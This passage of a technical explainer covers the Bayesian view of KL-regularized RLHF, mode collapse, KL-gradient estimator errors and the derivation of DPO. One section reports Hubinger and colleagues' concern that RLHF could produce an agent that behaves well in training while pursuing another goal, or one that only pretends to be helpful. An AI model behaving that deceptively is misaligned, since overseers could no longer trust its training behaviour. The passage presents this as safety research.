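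One explanation is that many of these recipes use automatic checks as rewards, which are harder to exploit than a learned reward model. Another is that RL tends to keep the policy near its starting point anyway, because it trains on the policy's own responses. Lambert cites research finding that, among the policies that solve a new task, RL favors those with a small KL divergence from the original model. Closeness to the starting model may therefore still matter, but without the penalty, π* is no longer the objective's target.

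When a model writes one response under a KL penalty, Bayesian inference and RL describe the same problem, but the inference description is more informative about the solution. RL is the more direct description when developers drop the penalty, or when the model acts in an environment whose replies it can't choose.

### Choosing a target and reaching it

The most practical part of Korbak and colleagues' account is that it separates modelling from inference. Modelling means writing down the distribution the language model should have, and inference means finding a way to sample from it. If a trained model behaves badly, the target may be wrong or the model may approximate a good target poorly, and developers would need to fix these problems in different ways.

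The target can also be defined without exponentiating a reward. For a dialogue system that must never curse, Korbak and colleagues multiply the reference policy by an indicator b(y) and rescale the result. They define b as 1 if the text contains a curse and 0 otherwise, but these values are reversed, since the system would then produce only texts with curses. With the values swapped, texts with curses have zero probability, and all others keep their relative odds. If 2% of the reference policy's texts contain a curse, each of the others becomes about 2% more probable. This posterior comes from conditioning in the literal sense, because anyone can check whether a text contains a curse.

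RLHF is one of several ways to carry out the inference, and it trains a network to approximate the target. For the curse-free target, developers can instead sample from the reference policy and discard any text with a curse, which gives samples from the exact posterior without training. Filtering takes many samples when few texts pass, but it lets developers inspect text from a target before they train a model on it.

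Korbak and colleagues call their proposal preliminary. They take the reward model as given, although the choice of annotators and instructions affects what it rewards. They say the Bayesian account offers little guidance on settings such as hyperparameters and does not yet explain why, in earlier experiments, the average reward during RLHF training was roughly linear in the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy.

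The formula for π* explains part of this pattern. If the rewards of the reference policy's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the tilt raises the average reward by s²/β and produces a divergence of s²/(2β²). The gain is therefore s√2 times the square root of the divergence. In the three-response example, the ratio of the gain to the square root of the divergence is nearly constant, at 1.14 for β = 1 and 1.11 for β = 0.5. However, this calculation compares the optimal policies for different values of β, while the experiments tracked policies as they were trained toward an optimum.

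### The RLHF conditioning hypothesis

Hubinger and colleagues apply the Bayesian account to a question about safety. They treat a pretrained language model as a predictor of the data that a collection process would find in the world. A prompt conditions the predictor on an observation, and it then predicts what follows. Their "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" holds that RLHF also produces a predictor, one that conditions the pretrained distribution in a particular way, rather than something else, such as an agent that tries to get high reward.

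The difference matters because developers could make a predictor safer by choosing a suitable condition and a matching reward. An agent, however, might behave well during training while pursuing another goal, and changing the condition would not assure developers that it had stopped pursuing that goal. Hubinger and colleagues call the hypothesis "plausible, but uncertain".

They think Korbak and colleagues' result supports the hypothesis if the result holds in practice. Even then, the result concerns only the probabilities of responses. Two networks can give the same probabilities on every training prompt but compute them in different ways and behave differently on new prompts. We can't work out from the equation for π* which kind of network training will produce.

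Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways the hypothesis could fail. If the result of training depends heavily on the path it takes, RLHF might start with a model that predicts a helpful agent, then keep the part that plans and optimizes and discard the rest of the prediction, leaving a model that acts as an agent itself. If training instead tends toward the simplest solution whatever the path, it could favor an agent with a simple goal that works out for itself what earns a high reward. RLHF, unlike prompting, has to store the condition in the model's weights, and a complicated condition could take more information to encode than such an agent. They consider the hypothesis more likely to hold in the path-dependent case, where starting from a predictor helps, and suggest that a KL penalty or some continued pretraining could preserve the original ability to predict.

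Even if RLHF produces a conditioned predictor, developers may not know what the condition is. A reward for helpfulness could lead the model to predict a very helpful AI, an AI that pretends to be helpful, or a helpful text. All of these could earn the same reward in training. Similarly, a reward for images that people find beautiful could select for beauty, for one rater's taste, or for the work of someone who wants to please the rater.

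A reward of 1 for images that contain a cat and 0 for all others is easier to interpret, but as with Dymetman's validity checker, it amounts to full conditioning only as β approaches 0. If 1% of the reference policy's images contain a cat, the optimal policy produces cats 2.7% of the time at β = 1 and 99.6% of the time at β = 0.1.

Hubinger and colleagues also note that models fine-tuned with RL often settle on one kind of high-reward response and neglect others that are equally good, which the Bayesian optimum π* would not do.

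## Does training reach the posterior?

The loss of variety that Hubinger and colleagues noted also appears in reasoning tasks. Performance on these tasks is often measured by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write that training on automatically checked answers often raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k.

If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the tilted distribution π* makes a correct answer more likely on every problem that the reference policy sometimes solves, so pass@k rises for every k. A fall in pass@k therefore means that the trained policy isn't π* on those problems. The tests usually use problems that the model didn't train on, which may explain part of the difference. The network may also be unable to represent π*, or the training algorithm may not find it. Some researchers attribute part of the fall to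 π* itself, which can concentrate its probability on very few answers.

### Two directions of divergence

When a network cannot represent π* exactly, the direction of the divergence determines which approximation is best. For example, the target might have two equal peaks at −3 and 3, each a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, while the model class contains only single normal curves.

| Approximation | Reverse KL, KL(π \|\| target) | Forward KL, KL(target \|\| π) |
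|---|---|---|
| Narrow curve on one peak | 0.69 | 8.31 |
| Wide curve over both peaks | 0.94 | 0.46 |

Reverse KL averages under the approximation, so missing a peak adds only log 2, or 0.69. Forward KL averages under the target, where half of the outcomes belong to the missing peak, so the wide curve has the lower forward KL. But the wide curve is highest at 0, midway between the peaks, where it is about 28 times as high as the target. If the peaks were two good answers, the wide curve would often produce a bad mixture of them.

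This is why textbooks call reverse KL "mode seeking" and forward KL "mass covering". In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out that the contrast depends on a restrictive model class. When they gave the approximation a separate probability for each outcome, minimizing either KL recovered both peaks. Language models are much closer to this flexible case than to a single normal curve, though they can't represent every distribution.

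The contrast can also reverse when a model already has several peaks. Lambert describes research on forgetting in which RL (reverse KL) moved the peak for a new task without moving the peak for older skills, while supervised fine-tuning (forward KL) shifted probability away from the older skills.

### When the target itself is narrow

In principle, the objective can have almost any target. If the reward is β log( p(y)/π_ref(y) ), the tilted distribution is exactly p. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses a reward of this kind to make a two-peaked mixture the optimum. Rewards from human preferences or automatic checks don't have this form, and GX-Chen and colleagues ask what shape they give the target. Because Z cancels in a ratio, the relative probability of two responses is simple:

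log( π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) ) = log( π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) )/β.

Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and differ in reward by 0.1. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the response with the higher reward is e^100 (about 10^43) times as likely as the other at the optimum. If the rewards are equal, the responses keep their reference odds whatever β is. Lowering β therefore doesn't make a correct answer that the reference policy rarely gives more likely relative to a common answer with the same reward.

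When both rewards and reference probabilities differ, only one value of β makes the two responses equally likely. In one simulation, two good responses had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and reference log-probabilities of about −4.05 and −5.95. They should be equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13, according to the formula, and the more likely response did change between β = 0.15 and 0.10.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that KL regularization prevents mode collapse, which seems to be the opposite conclusion. Its proof shows that the optimum gives every response a nonzero probability if the reference policy does. This is true, but that probability can be so small, for example 10^−43, that the response will practically never be sampled. The two papers define collapse differently and don't contradict each other mathematically.

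Researchers also disagree about what causes the loss of variety. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to the mode-seeking behavior of reverse KL. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty opposes but does not remove, and counters it by dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's current probability. GX-Chen and colleagues' argument about the target is the easiest to check because it needs only the formula above. It is strongest when rewards vary and β is small.

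When responses have equal rewards, whether the target has "collapsed" depends on what one wants from it. GX-Chen and colleagues want every high-reward response to have a high probability. Under Bayes' rule, however, evidence that doesn't distinguish between two possibilities shouldn't change their relative odds, so the posterior should be as narrow as the prior over equally rewarded responses, even if a developer would like more variety.

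Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the reward. It works as follows:

1. Set a threshold for a good response.
2. Among the good responses in a batch, choose the one that is most likely under the reference policy as the anchor, z.
3. Replace the reward of each good response y with r(z) + β log( π_ref(z)/π_ref(y) ), and leave the other rewards unchanged.

The added term cancels the reference probability in the tilt, so all good responses become equally likely at the optimum. In Dymetman's example with three valid responses, the probability of each would approach one third as β falls.

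GX-Chen and colleagues first tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, with a task in which the answers "1" and "2" both earned full reward. With the ordinary KL penalty, all but one run ended up giving only one answer, mostly 1, which the base model favored. With MARA, many runs gave the two answers almost equally often. The target explains why training favored 1, but it explains the complete loss of 2 only if the base model almost never gave that answer. It can't explain the minority of runs that ended on 2, so something in the training process must have added to the collapse.

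The evidence from more realistic tasks is weaker. On creative questions, the reverse-KL version of MARA scored 1.45 on a separate reward model, compared with 1.32 and 1.28 for two standard algorithms, with standard errors of about 0.1. It gave slightly more distinct kinds of answers, but a measure of variety in meaning did not improve. In two drug-design tasks, MARA found 4–12% more high-reward molecules.

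MARA also removes the prior where it may be most useful. A flawed reward model scores some strange texts too highly, and MARA adds a bonus to any text that scores above the threshold but is unlikely under the reference policy. MARA therefore seems safer with a reliable checker than with a learned reward.

### Right-or-wrong rewards

With a right-or-wrong checker, the optimum approaches the reference policy conditioned on validity as β falls. Dymetman calls this limit the filtered model, and he writes the formula for the target in terms of the share of valid responses. In log odds, it is

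log odds of validity under π* = log odds under π_ref + 1/β.

Reaching 90% valid responses requires β = 0.23 if the reference policy succeeds 10% of the time and β = 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. Dymetman suggests choosing the share of valid responses directly, because the same β produces different shares for different models. A β of 0.001 is extreme because it adds 1,000 to the log odds of a valid response, so an exact optimum would practically never produce an invalid one.

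As β approaches zero, the forward divergence, KL(filtered model || π*), also approaches zero. In the five-outcome example, where the reference policy is valid half the time, it falls from 0.313 at β = 1 to 0.007 at β = 0.2. But the reverse divergence, KL(π* || filtered model), is infinite for every positive β, because π* gives invalid responses some probability and the filtered model gives them none. An ordinary language model gives every possible token at least a tiny probability, so its reverse divergence from the filtered model is infinite too. Developers therefore can't use reverse KL to train directly toward the filtered model, however small they make β.

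Dymetman compares four policies for the five outcomes. The reference probabilities are 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18 for the valid responses and 0.25 for each invalid one. One policy nearly matches the filtered model but gives 7% of its probability to invalid responses. Another puts 88% on the third response. The distance in the table is total variation, the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The last two columns give the value of the KL-penalized objective.

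| Policy | Share valid | Distance from filtered model | Objective at β = 0.1 | Objective at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 1.00 | 0 | 0.931 | 0.993 |
| Near copy | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.886 | 0.926 |
| Lopsided | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.858 | 0.968 |
| Always the first response | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.770 | 0.977 |

The filtered model has the highest score at both values of β. Of the other three, the near copy scores highest at β = 0.1, but the policy that always gives the first response scores highest at β = 0.01. If a network can represent those three but not the filtered model, maximizing the score with a small β selects the policy that always gives the first response, which has no variety.

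Networks may well be in this position. A network can always give one correct answer just by memorizing it, but to match the filtered model it has to compute, at each token, how likely the reference policy is to finish correctly from there. That can be as hard as solving the problem. Dymetman cites proofs that for some simple checkers no standard autoregressive model can do this.

Dymetman demonstrates the effect with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, that are valid if the first and last tokens match. In his policy, each token's probabilities depend only on the token before it, so the third token can't depend directly on the first. Training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222 at β = 0.2, and 97% on 000 alone at β = 0.1. Other policies in the same class were much closer to the filtered model, but the best of them by forward KL produced valid sequences only 39% of the time.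 A developer who needs correct answers might reasonably prefer the collapsed policy. Larger networks are less limited, and Dymetman calls his general argument a qualitative prediction.

Collapse also occurred when he used a policy class that did contain the filtered model. Starting training from the solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse, so the result depends on the path training takes as well as on the optimum.

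### Sampling from the target

Developers can also leave the model's weights alone and draw samples that approximate π*. The simplest method is best-of-n: draw n responses from the reference policy and keep the one with the highest reward. Let F(y) be the share of the reference policy's responses that score lower than y. If there are no ties, the selected response has the distribution

π_n(y) = n F(y)^(n−1) π_ref(y).

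This is a tilted distribution, but for the reward log F(y), with β = 1/(n−1), instead of r(y). Only the ranking of the responses matters. The average of log F under π_n is −1/n, so the divergence from the reference policy is

KL(π_n || π_ref) = log n + (n−1)(−1/n) = log n − (n−1)/n.

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the reference model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Because this bound grows slowly, best-of-n needs a huge number of samples to move as far from the reference model as RL can.

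If ties are possible, the formula gives an upper bound on the divergence. When the checker only marks responses right or wrong and ties are broken at random, best-of-n produces exactly the posterior π* for some value of β. In the five-outcome example, best-of-4 gives a valid response 15 times out of 16, and the valid responses keep the same odds relative to each other as under the reference model. This is π* at β = 0.37, and its divergence is 0.46, below the formula's bound of 0.64.

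Importance sampling can approximate sampling from π* for any reward. It draws K responses from the reference policy, weights each by exp(r/β), and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. The distribution of the chosen response approaches π* as K grows. When β is small, the highest-reward response has nearly all the weight, so the method is close to best-of-K.

Weighting only complete responses wastes computation on those that begin badly. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo extends many partial responses at once and weights them along the way with a "twist" function, which estimates the desirability of the text so far, the quantity z in the token-by-token formula for π*. The algorithm copies promising partial responses and drops poor ones, and the final weights correct for errors in the estimates. With exact twists, every response is a sample from π*. A poor twist function doesn't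 change the target, but it increases the number of samples needed.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) uses related methods to correct a weakness in RL. RL directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when the policy samples it, so progress slows as bad responses become rare. Zhao and colleagues train a second model to find low-reward responses, reweight its samples with importance sampling, and lower the probability of those responses in the main model. They fit the second model with a forward KL divergence to encourage it to cover many kinds of failure.

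In a toy test with two-token continuations, standard RL quickly made offensive outputs less likely but then made little further progress. The new method kept making them less likely and reached almost the same average reward. Each of its updates takes about twice as much computation, so Zhao and colleagues gave it half as many.

A model can also be trained on samples from the target. GX-Chen and colleagues note that fine-tuning only on high-reward responses approximates minimizing forward KL to a filtered target. This avoids the infinite divergence that rules out reverse KL, but it requires enough correct samples to learn from.

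### Errors in the gradient of the penalty

Whether a program minimizes KL(π || π*) depends on how it computes the penalty. The divergence is the average of a log-ratio over responses from π, and both the log-ratio and the probabilities of the responses depend on π. Many programs estimate the divergence from samples and apply automatic differentiation to the estimate, which accounts only for the log-ratio's dependence on π. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that this usually gives the wrong gradient.

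For the plain log-ratio, log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ), the average gradient is zero, because

Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇ 1 = 0.

A program with this error adds noise to training but has no effective penalty. Another popular estimate adds π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1 to the log-ratio. The added term averages to zero and makes the estimate less noisy, but differentiating this estimate gives the gradient of the forward penalty, KL(π_ref || π). Training then approaches the optimum for that penalty rather than π*.

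Tang and Munos found these problems in widely used open-source libraries and in published pseudocode for GRPO, the variant of PPO used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, the model stayed close to the reference and the choice between the two directions made little difference. The choice mattered much more when they trained a model of the same size to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, where the two policies started far apart.

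A program can subtract the estimate of the KL divergence from the reward, as in InstructGPT, or put it in the loss and differentiate it, as in GRPO. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of this choice on two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

| Estimate | Where it goes | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | Reward | Correct | Stable |
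| Log-ratio | Loss | Zero on average | Sometimes unstable |
| Lower-noise estimate | Reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse |
| Lower-noise estimate | Loss | Forward KL at each token | Stable |

The correct version also gave better results than the stable but incorrect one. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain for Qwen2.5-7B, and 16% and 4% for Llama-3.1-8B. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang et al., 2026) reports gains of up to 6 percentage points on competition mathematics with a corrected KL objective, but its method also changes other parts of training, so the correction may explain only some of the gain.

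### Stopping early and dropping the penalty

Developers rarely train until the policy stops changing. When β is small, the stopping point can affect the final policy more than β does. If the reference policy solves 1% of the problems, the filtered model's divergence from it is 4.6 nats, which at β = 0.001 incurs a penalty of less than 0.005 points of reward. A penalty this small barely affects the direction of training, and how far the policy moves depends largely on the learning rate and number of steps.

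Under ideal conditions, early stopping could replace the KL penalty for leaving the starting model. Suppose that each update exactly maximizes the reward minus a KL penalty for leaving the current policy. As with two updates on the same reward, k updates with coefficient b then produce the tilted distribution for β = b/k. Stopping earlier is therefore equivalent to choosing a larger β, and the policy is a posterior after every update.

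Ordinary gradient ascent doesn't follow this path. In one example, each of Dymetman's five responses has its own adjustable score, a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and training maximizes the average reward using exact gradients and tiny steps. The gradient for each score is the response's current probability times the difference between its reward and the average, so among valid responses, the scores of the more probable ones rise faster. When valid responses have 97% of the total probability, the second response accounts for 68% of that share, compared with 44% in the filtered model. If training continues indefinitely, its share approaches 100%. This happens even though every valid response has the same reward and there is no sampling error or limit on the model class. A positive β would eventually restore the reference odds among valid responses, but training may stop before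 then.

Setting β = 0 removes the prior from the objective. Dymetman stresses that this differs from letting β approach 0. For any fixed competitor, the filtered model scores higher once β is small enough. At β = 0, however, it ties with every other policy that always gives valid answers, including one that always gives the same answer.

Some of the Bayesian account still applies. The starting model determines which responses training will sample, and a correct answer that is never sampled can't be rewarded. The filtered model remains a useful standard for judging how much variety the trained model has lost, and developers can estimate it by sampling responses and checking them. KL divergence is also a useful measurement. Lambert reports research in which the divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task, predicted how much the model forgot about older tasks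 (R² = 0.96). None of this makes the trained policy a posterior, because the result also depends on the algorithm and on when training stops.

Several published recipes for reasoning models have dropped the penalty. Besides the GLM-5 and Kimi recipes, Dymetman cites two 2025 papers, including one on the open-source training system DAPO, which argue that the penalty is too conservative for long chains of reasoning. Shah and colleagues found that performance on mathematics improved as β decreased among the positive values they compared. They also trained on responses from outdated versions of the policy, which is common in large runs because it saves waiting time. No version of the penalty has an exact gradient in that setting, but the two that were stable before also stabilized otherwise unstable training. They note that regularly replacing the reference policy with a newer one can close the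 gap between runs with and without a penalty.

GLM-5, Kimi and DAPO come from groups that release model weights or code, so their recipes aren't good evidence of what more secretive developers do. Lambert's statement that most RLHF implementations use a KL penalty doesn't show what those developers do either, since it covers a wide range of projects and doesn't give the coefficient, estimator or stopping rule for each model. Without those details, outsiders can't tell how close a commercial model is to the posterior for its reward.

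## How is direct preference optimization derived from the same objective?

RLHF starts with a reward and looks for the optimal policy. Computing that policy exactly requires Z(x), so developers approximate it with reinforcement learning. DPO starts with a policy and uses the formula for the tilted distribution to find the reward for which that policy would be optimal, which is much easier to compute.

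### The derivation

1. Take the logarithm of both sides of the formula for the optimum:

   log π*(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x,y)/β − log Z(x).

2. Solve for the reward:

   r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

3. Put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model, which needs only the difference r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂).

4. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels:

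   P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( β log( π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β log( π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x) ) ).

5. Nobody knows π*, so replace it with the policy in training, π, and choose the π that makes the observed comparisons most probable. This means minimizing

   loss(π) = − E[ log σ( r̂(x,y_w) − r̂(x,y_l) ) ], where r̂(x,y) = β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ).

The quantity r̂ is the implicit reward. Each comparison requires only four log-probabilities, two from the policy and two from the frozen reference.

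In the earlier example with three responses and β = 1, the implicit rewards of the optimal policy are as follows.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Optimal probability | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
| Implicit reward | −1.027 | −0.027 | 0.973 |

Each implicit reward is lower than the true reward by log Z, or 1.027, so the differences between rewards are correct. The policy therefore implies that people prefer C to A with probability σ(2), or 0.881, which is the same probability that the true rewards give.

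At the start of training, π equals π_ref, all implicit rewards are zero, and every predicted preference is 50%. The loss is then log 2, or 0.693. If labelers compare the three pairs equally often and choose as Bradley–Terry assumes, the loss falls to 0.510 at the optimum. It stays above zero because the labelers' choices are partly random.

The comparisons don't determine β, so developers have to choose it, as in RLHF. With β = 0.5, the best policy for the same data puts 80% of its probability on C, and its implicit rewards are −1.306, −0.306 and 0.694. The differences are still 1 and 2, so this policy predicts the same preferences as the first one. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default, so a two-point difference in reward requires the log-ratios of the two responses to differ by 20.

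The substitution also works for other kinds of feedback whose probability depends only on reward differences between responses to the same prompt. One example is the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. It picks the best response with probability proportional to exp(r), then picks each next best response from the rest in the same way. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to incomplete rankings of computer programs, in which one program ranks above another only if it passes every test the other passes and at least one more. The paper adds up the probabilities of all full rankings that fit these comparisons.

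Suppose we know only that C ranks above A. The rankings C-B-A, C-A-B and B-C-A are consistent with this, and their probabilities are 0.486, 0.179 and 0.216. These add up to 0.881, which is the Bradley–Terry probability that C is preferred to A when only those two are compared, so including B doesn't change the probability.

In a small experiment on filling in parts of a program, this method reached a 90% chance of producing a fully correct program after about 100,000 samples. GRPO with a reward only for passing every test had not reached 90% after 512,000.

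### Which reward does DPO learn?

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions r and r′ equivalent if r′(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x), where f depends only on the prompt. They show in two lemmas that equivalent rewards predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy, as we saw earlier when shifting rewards by a constant. DPO therefore doesn't need the level of the reward, which comparisons can't determine anyway.

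By Theorem 1 of the DPO paper, every class of equivalent rewards contains a reward of the form β log(π/π_ref) if β is positive and the reference policy gives every response a positive probability. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward in the class gives this reward, which is the implicit reward of the optimal policy and has a partition function of 1. In the example, the rewards (0, 1, 2) and (10, 11, 12) both become (−1.027, −0.027, 0.973).

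Each class contains only one such reward. If two policies π and π′ had implicit rewards that differed by f(x), then π′(y|x) would equal π(y|x) exp(f(x)/β) for every y. Each policy's probabilities sum to one over y, so exp(f(x)/β) must be 1 and f(x) must be 0.

Subtracting β log Z(x) from the reward doesn't change the optimal policy, but without it, PPO's gradient estimates can be very noisy. PPO trains a value network to estimate a suitable baseline, which is hard to do well. The implicit reward already includes the subtraction.

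The theorem allows π to be any distribution, but a real network can't represent every distribution, and this limit affects whether DPO matches RLHF. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, note that the implicit reward is undefined when the reference probability is zero and poorly calibrated when it is close to zero.

The subtitle of the paper that introduced DPO, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", follows from the theorem. Any policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, even one never trained on preferences. For example, the reference policy's implicit reward is zero for every response, so the KL penalty makes the reference policy itself optimal. Being optimal for its implicit reward is therefore no evidence that a model is good, and the evidence has to come from how well that reward predicts people's choices.

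### The gradient

The gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights is

∇loss = − β E[ σ( r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w) ) · ( ∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x) ) ].

Training minimizes the loss, so it moves the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient. The final bracket raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, and the factor σ(…) sets how strongly. This factor is the probability, under the current implicit reward, that the labeler would have made the opposite choice. It is 0.881 when the implicit reward puts the preferred response two points behind and 0.119 when it puts that response two points ahead, so the pair has much less effect in the second case. An appendix to the paper prints this factor with the two responses swapped, which would give the most weight to pairs that the model already orders correctly.

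The reference policy appears in the gradient only through this factor, so removing the factor would also remove the reference policy from training. Rafailov and colleagues tried a related method called unlikelihood, which raises the probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones without such a factor. A model trained this way to summarize Reddit posts repeated the word "when" over and over. A log-probability has no lower limit, so making rejected responses even less likely can always improve the method's score.

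The factor also determines where training settles. Labelers in the example prefer C to B 73.1% of the time. When C's implicit reward is one point higher, each choice of C has a factor of 0.269 and each choice of B has a factor of 0.731. The average push toward C (0.731 × 0.269) then cancels the average push toward B (0.269 × 0.731).

However, the DPO loss has no term that measures the policy's overall divergence from the reference. Raheja and Pochhi argue that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution, not during training, and that this makes DPO easier to overfit than PPO.

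### What kind of inference is this?

DPO estimates a reward by maximum likelihood, with the reward written in terms of a policy. Like standard reward-model training, it has no prior over rewards and returns a single estimate with no measure of uncertainty. The prior π_ref applies only to responses.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) describes what this estimate approaches with unlimited data. Suppose people choose according to Bradley–Terry with some true reward. Among the implicit rewards the network can express, DPO finds the one whose predicted preferences have the smallest KL divergence from the true ones, averaged over pairs according to how often each pair appears in the data. If the network can express the true reward (up to a function of the prompt), the fit can be exact. Otherwise, the reward DPO finds depends on which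 pairs the developers collected.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) classifies both RLHF and DPO as inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from human behavior or feedback. RLHF trains a separate reward network, while DPO leaves the reward implicit in the policy, where anyone with the policy and the reference model can calculate it.

### The implicit reward of a single token

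The derivation treats a whole response as one action, but a language model chooses one token at a time. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive DPO again with each token as an action and the text so far as the state. They use the value V of a state, which is the highest expected future reward, minus KL penalties, that any policy could get from there. It equals β times the log of the desirability z from the control theory discussed earlier. At each step, the optimal policy satisfies

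β log( π*(token | text) / π_ref(token | text) ) = r(text, token) + V(text + token) − V(text).

The left side is the token's implicit reward. The right side is the token's immediate reward plus the change in future value, which is called an advantage in reinforcement learning.

In the example at β = 1, A begins with "No" while B and C begin with "Yes", and the reward arrives only when the response is complete.

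| Step | V before | V after | Reward earned | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 1.027 | 0 | 0 | −1.027 |
| "Yes" | 1.027 | 1.523 | 0 | 0.496 |
| From "Yes" to B | 1.523 | 0 | 1 | −0.523 |
| From "Yes" to C | 1.523 | 0 | 2 | 0.477 |

The two steps to C add up to 0.973, the same implicit reward as before. In general, the intermediate values cancel in the sum, leaving the response's total reward minus V at the prompt. V at the prompt is β log Z(x), so it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, as in step 4 of the derivation.

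"Yes" has a positive implicit reward because it leads to C, even though labelers judged only complete responses. Deciding which parts of a response deserve credit for its success is called credit assignment. The comparisons still don't determine when a reward arrived. If "Yes" earned one point immediately and finishing with B or C earned 0 or 1, the totals, the preferences and the optimal policy would be the same. Such changes are called potential-based shaping. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that for a single step they reduce to the familiar shift by a function of the prompt. DPO again selects one version, in which V is zero in every state.

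The "Q" in the title refers to the Q-function, which gives the total future reward for taking an action and behaving optimally afterwards. In the token-level problem, this total includes the KL penalty. A language model turns scores called logits into token probabilities with a softmax, and the optimal policy does the same with Q/β. Any language model's logits can therefore serve as the optimal Q-function for some reward, though that reward may be strange. This is the token-level version of the fact that every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward.

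The evidence that DPO learns useful credit assignment is suggestive but limited. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, on Reddit summaries. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer, then changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level job to a management position. The implicit reward changed mostly at the tokens with the errors. This was an illustration with a few examples, so it doesn't measure how often the method works.

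They tested another consequence more systematically. If the logits contain the value of future text, searching for a high-reward response is equivalent to searching for one that is likely under the optimal policy. Beam search does this by keeping several of the most probable partial texts at each step. On 256 test posts, keeping five raised the model's win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries, as judged by GPT-4, by 10–15%. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which suggests that the search was exploiting errors in the learned reward.

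The implicit reward also helps explain why DPO training often makes even the preferred responses less likely, which surprised many users. Averaged over responses from the reference policy, the implicit reward is −β KL(π_ref || π), which is negative whenever the two policies differ. It is −0.327 in the example. Developers often fit the reference policy to the preferred responses before starting DPO. If those responses are typical of the reference policy, their probability has to fall on average, and the lost probability moves to other responses. When DPO followed this kind of fine-tuning in the Reddit experiment, the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected responses both fell, while the gap between them grew. Without the fine-tuning, the preferred responses kept a positive implicit reward.

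Some decline is normal by this argument, but a decline may still be harmful. The gain may go to responses that no labeler has seen, and Rafailov and colleagues warn that this could cause overfitting.

### The original experiments

In their 2023 paper, Rafailov and colleagues tested whether DPO's simpler training reduced quality. In the first test, a model had to continue the opening words of a movie review with positive sentiment, and an existing sentiment classifier served as the true reward. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on reviews, sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and used the classifier to rank them, which gave six pairs per opening. The classifier always ranked the more positive text higher, so the preferences had none of the randomness that the Bradley–Terry model assumes in human choices.

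"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" reports 22 training runs with several methods, varying how closely each policy had to stay to the reference. The PPO runs used target divergences from 3 to 12 nats, and the DPO runs used β between 0.05 and 5. The paper measures average reward and KL divergence every 100 steps. DPO had the highest reward at every level of divergence, even compared with a version of PPO that trained directly on the true reward, which was a classifier's score. No method can beat the exact optimum for the true reward at a given divergence, so the PPO runs must have fallen well short of it.

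In the second test, versions of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, summarized Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO about 57%, both at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable next token. PPO's win rate dropped much more at higher temperatures. In a direct comparison, people preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. They agreed with GPT-4 about as often as with one another, which gives some support for using GPT-4 as the judge. When the same models summarized news articles, which neither had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

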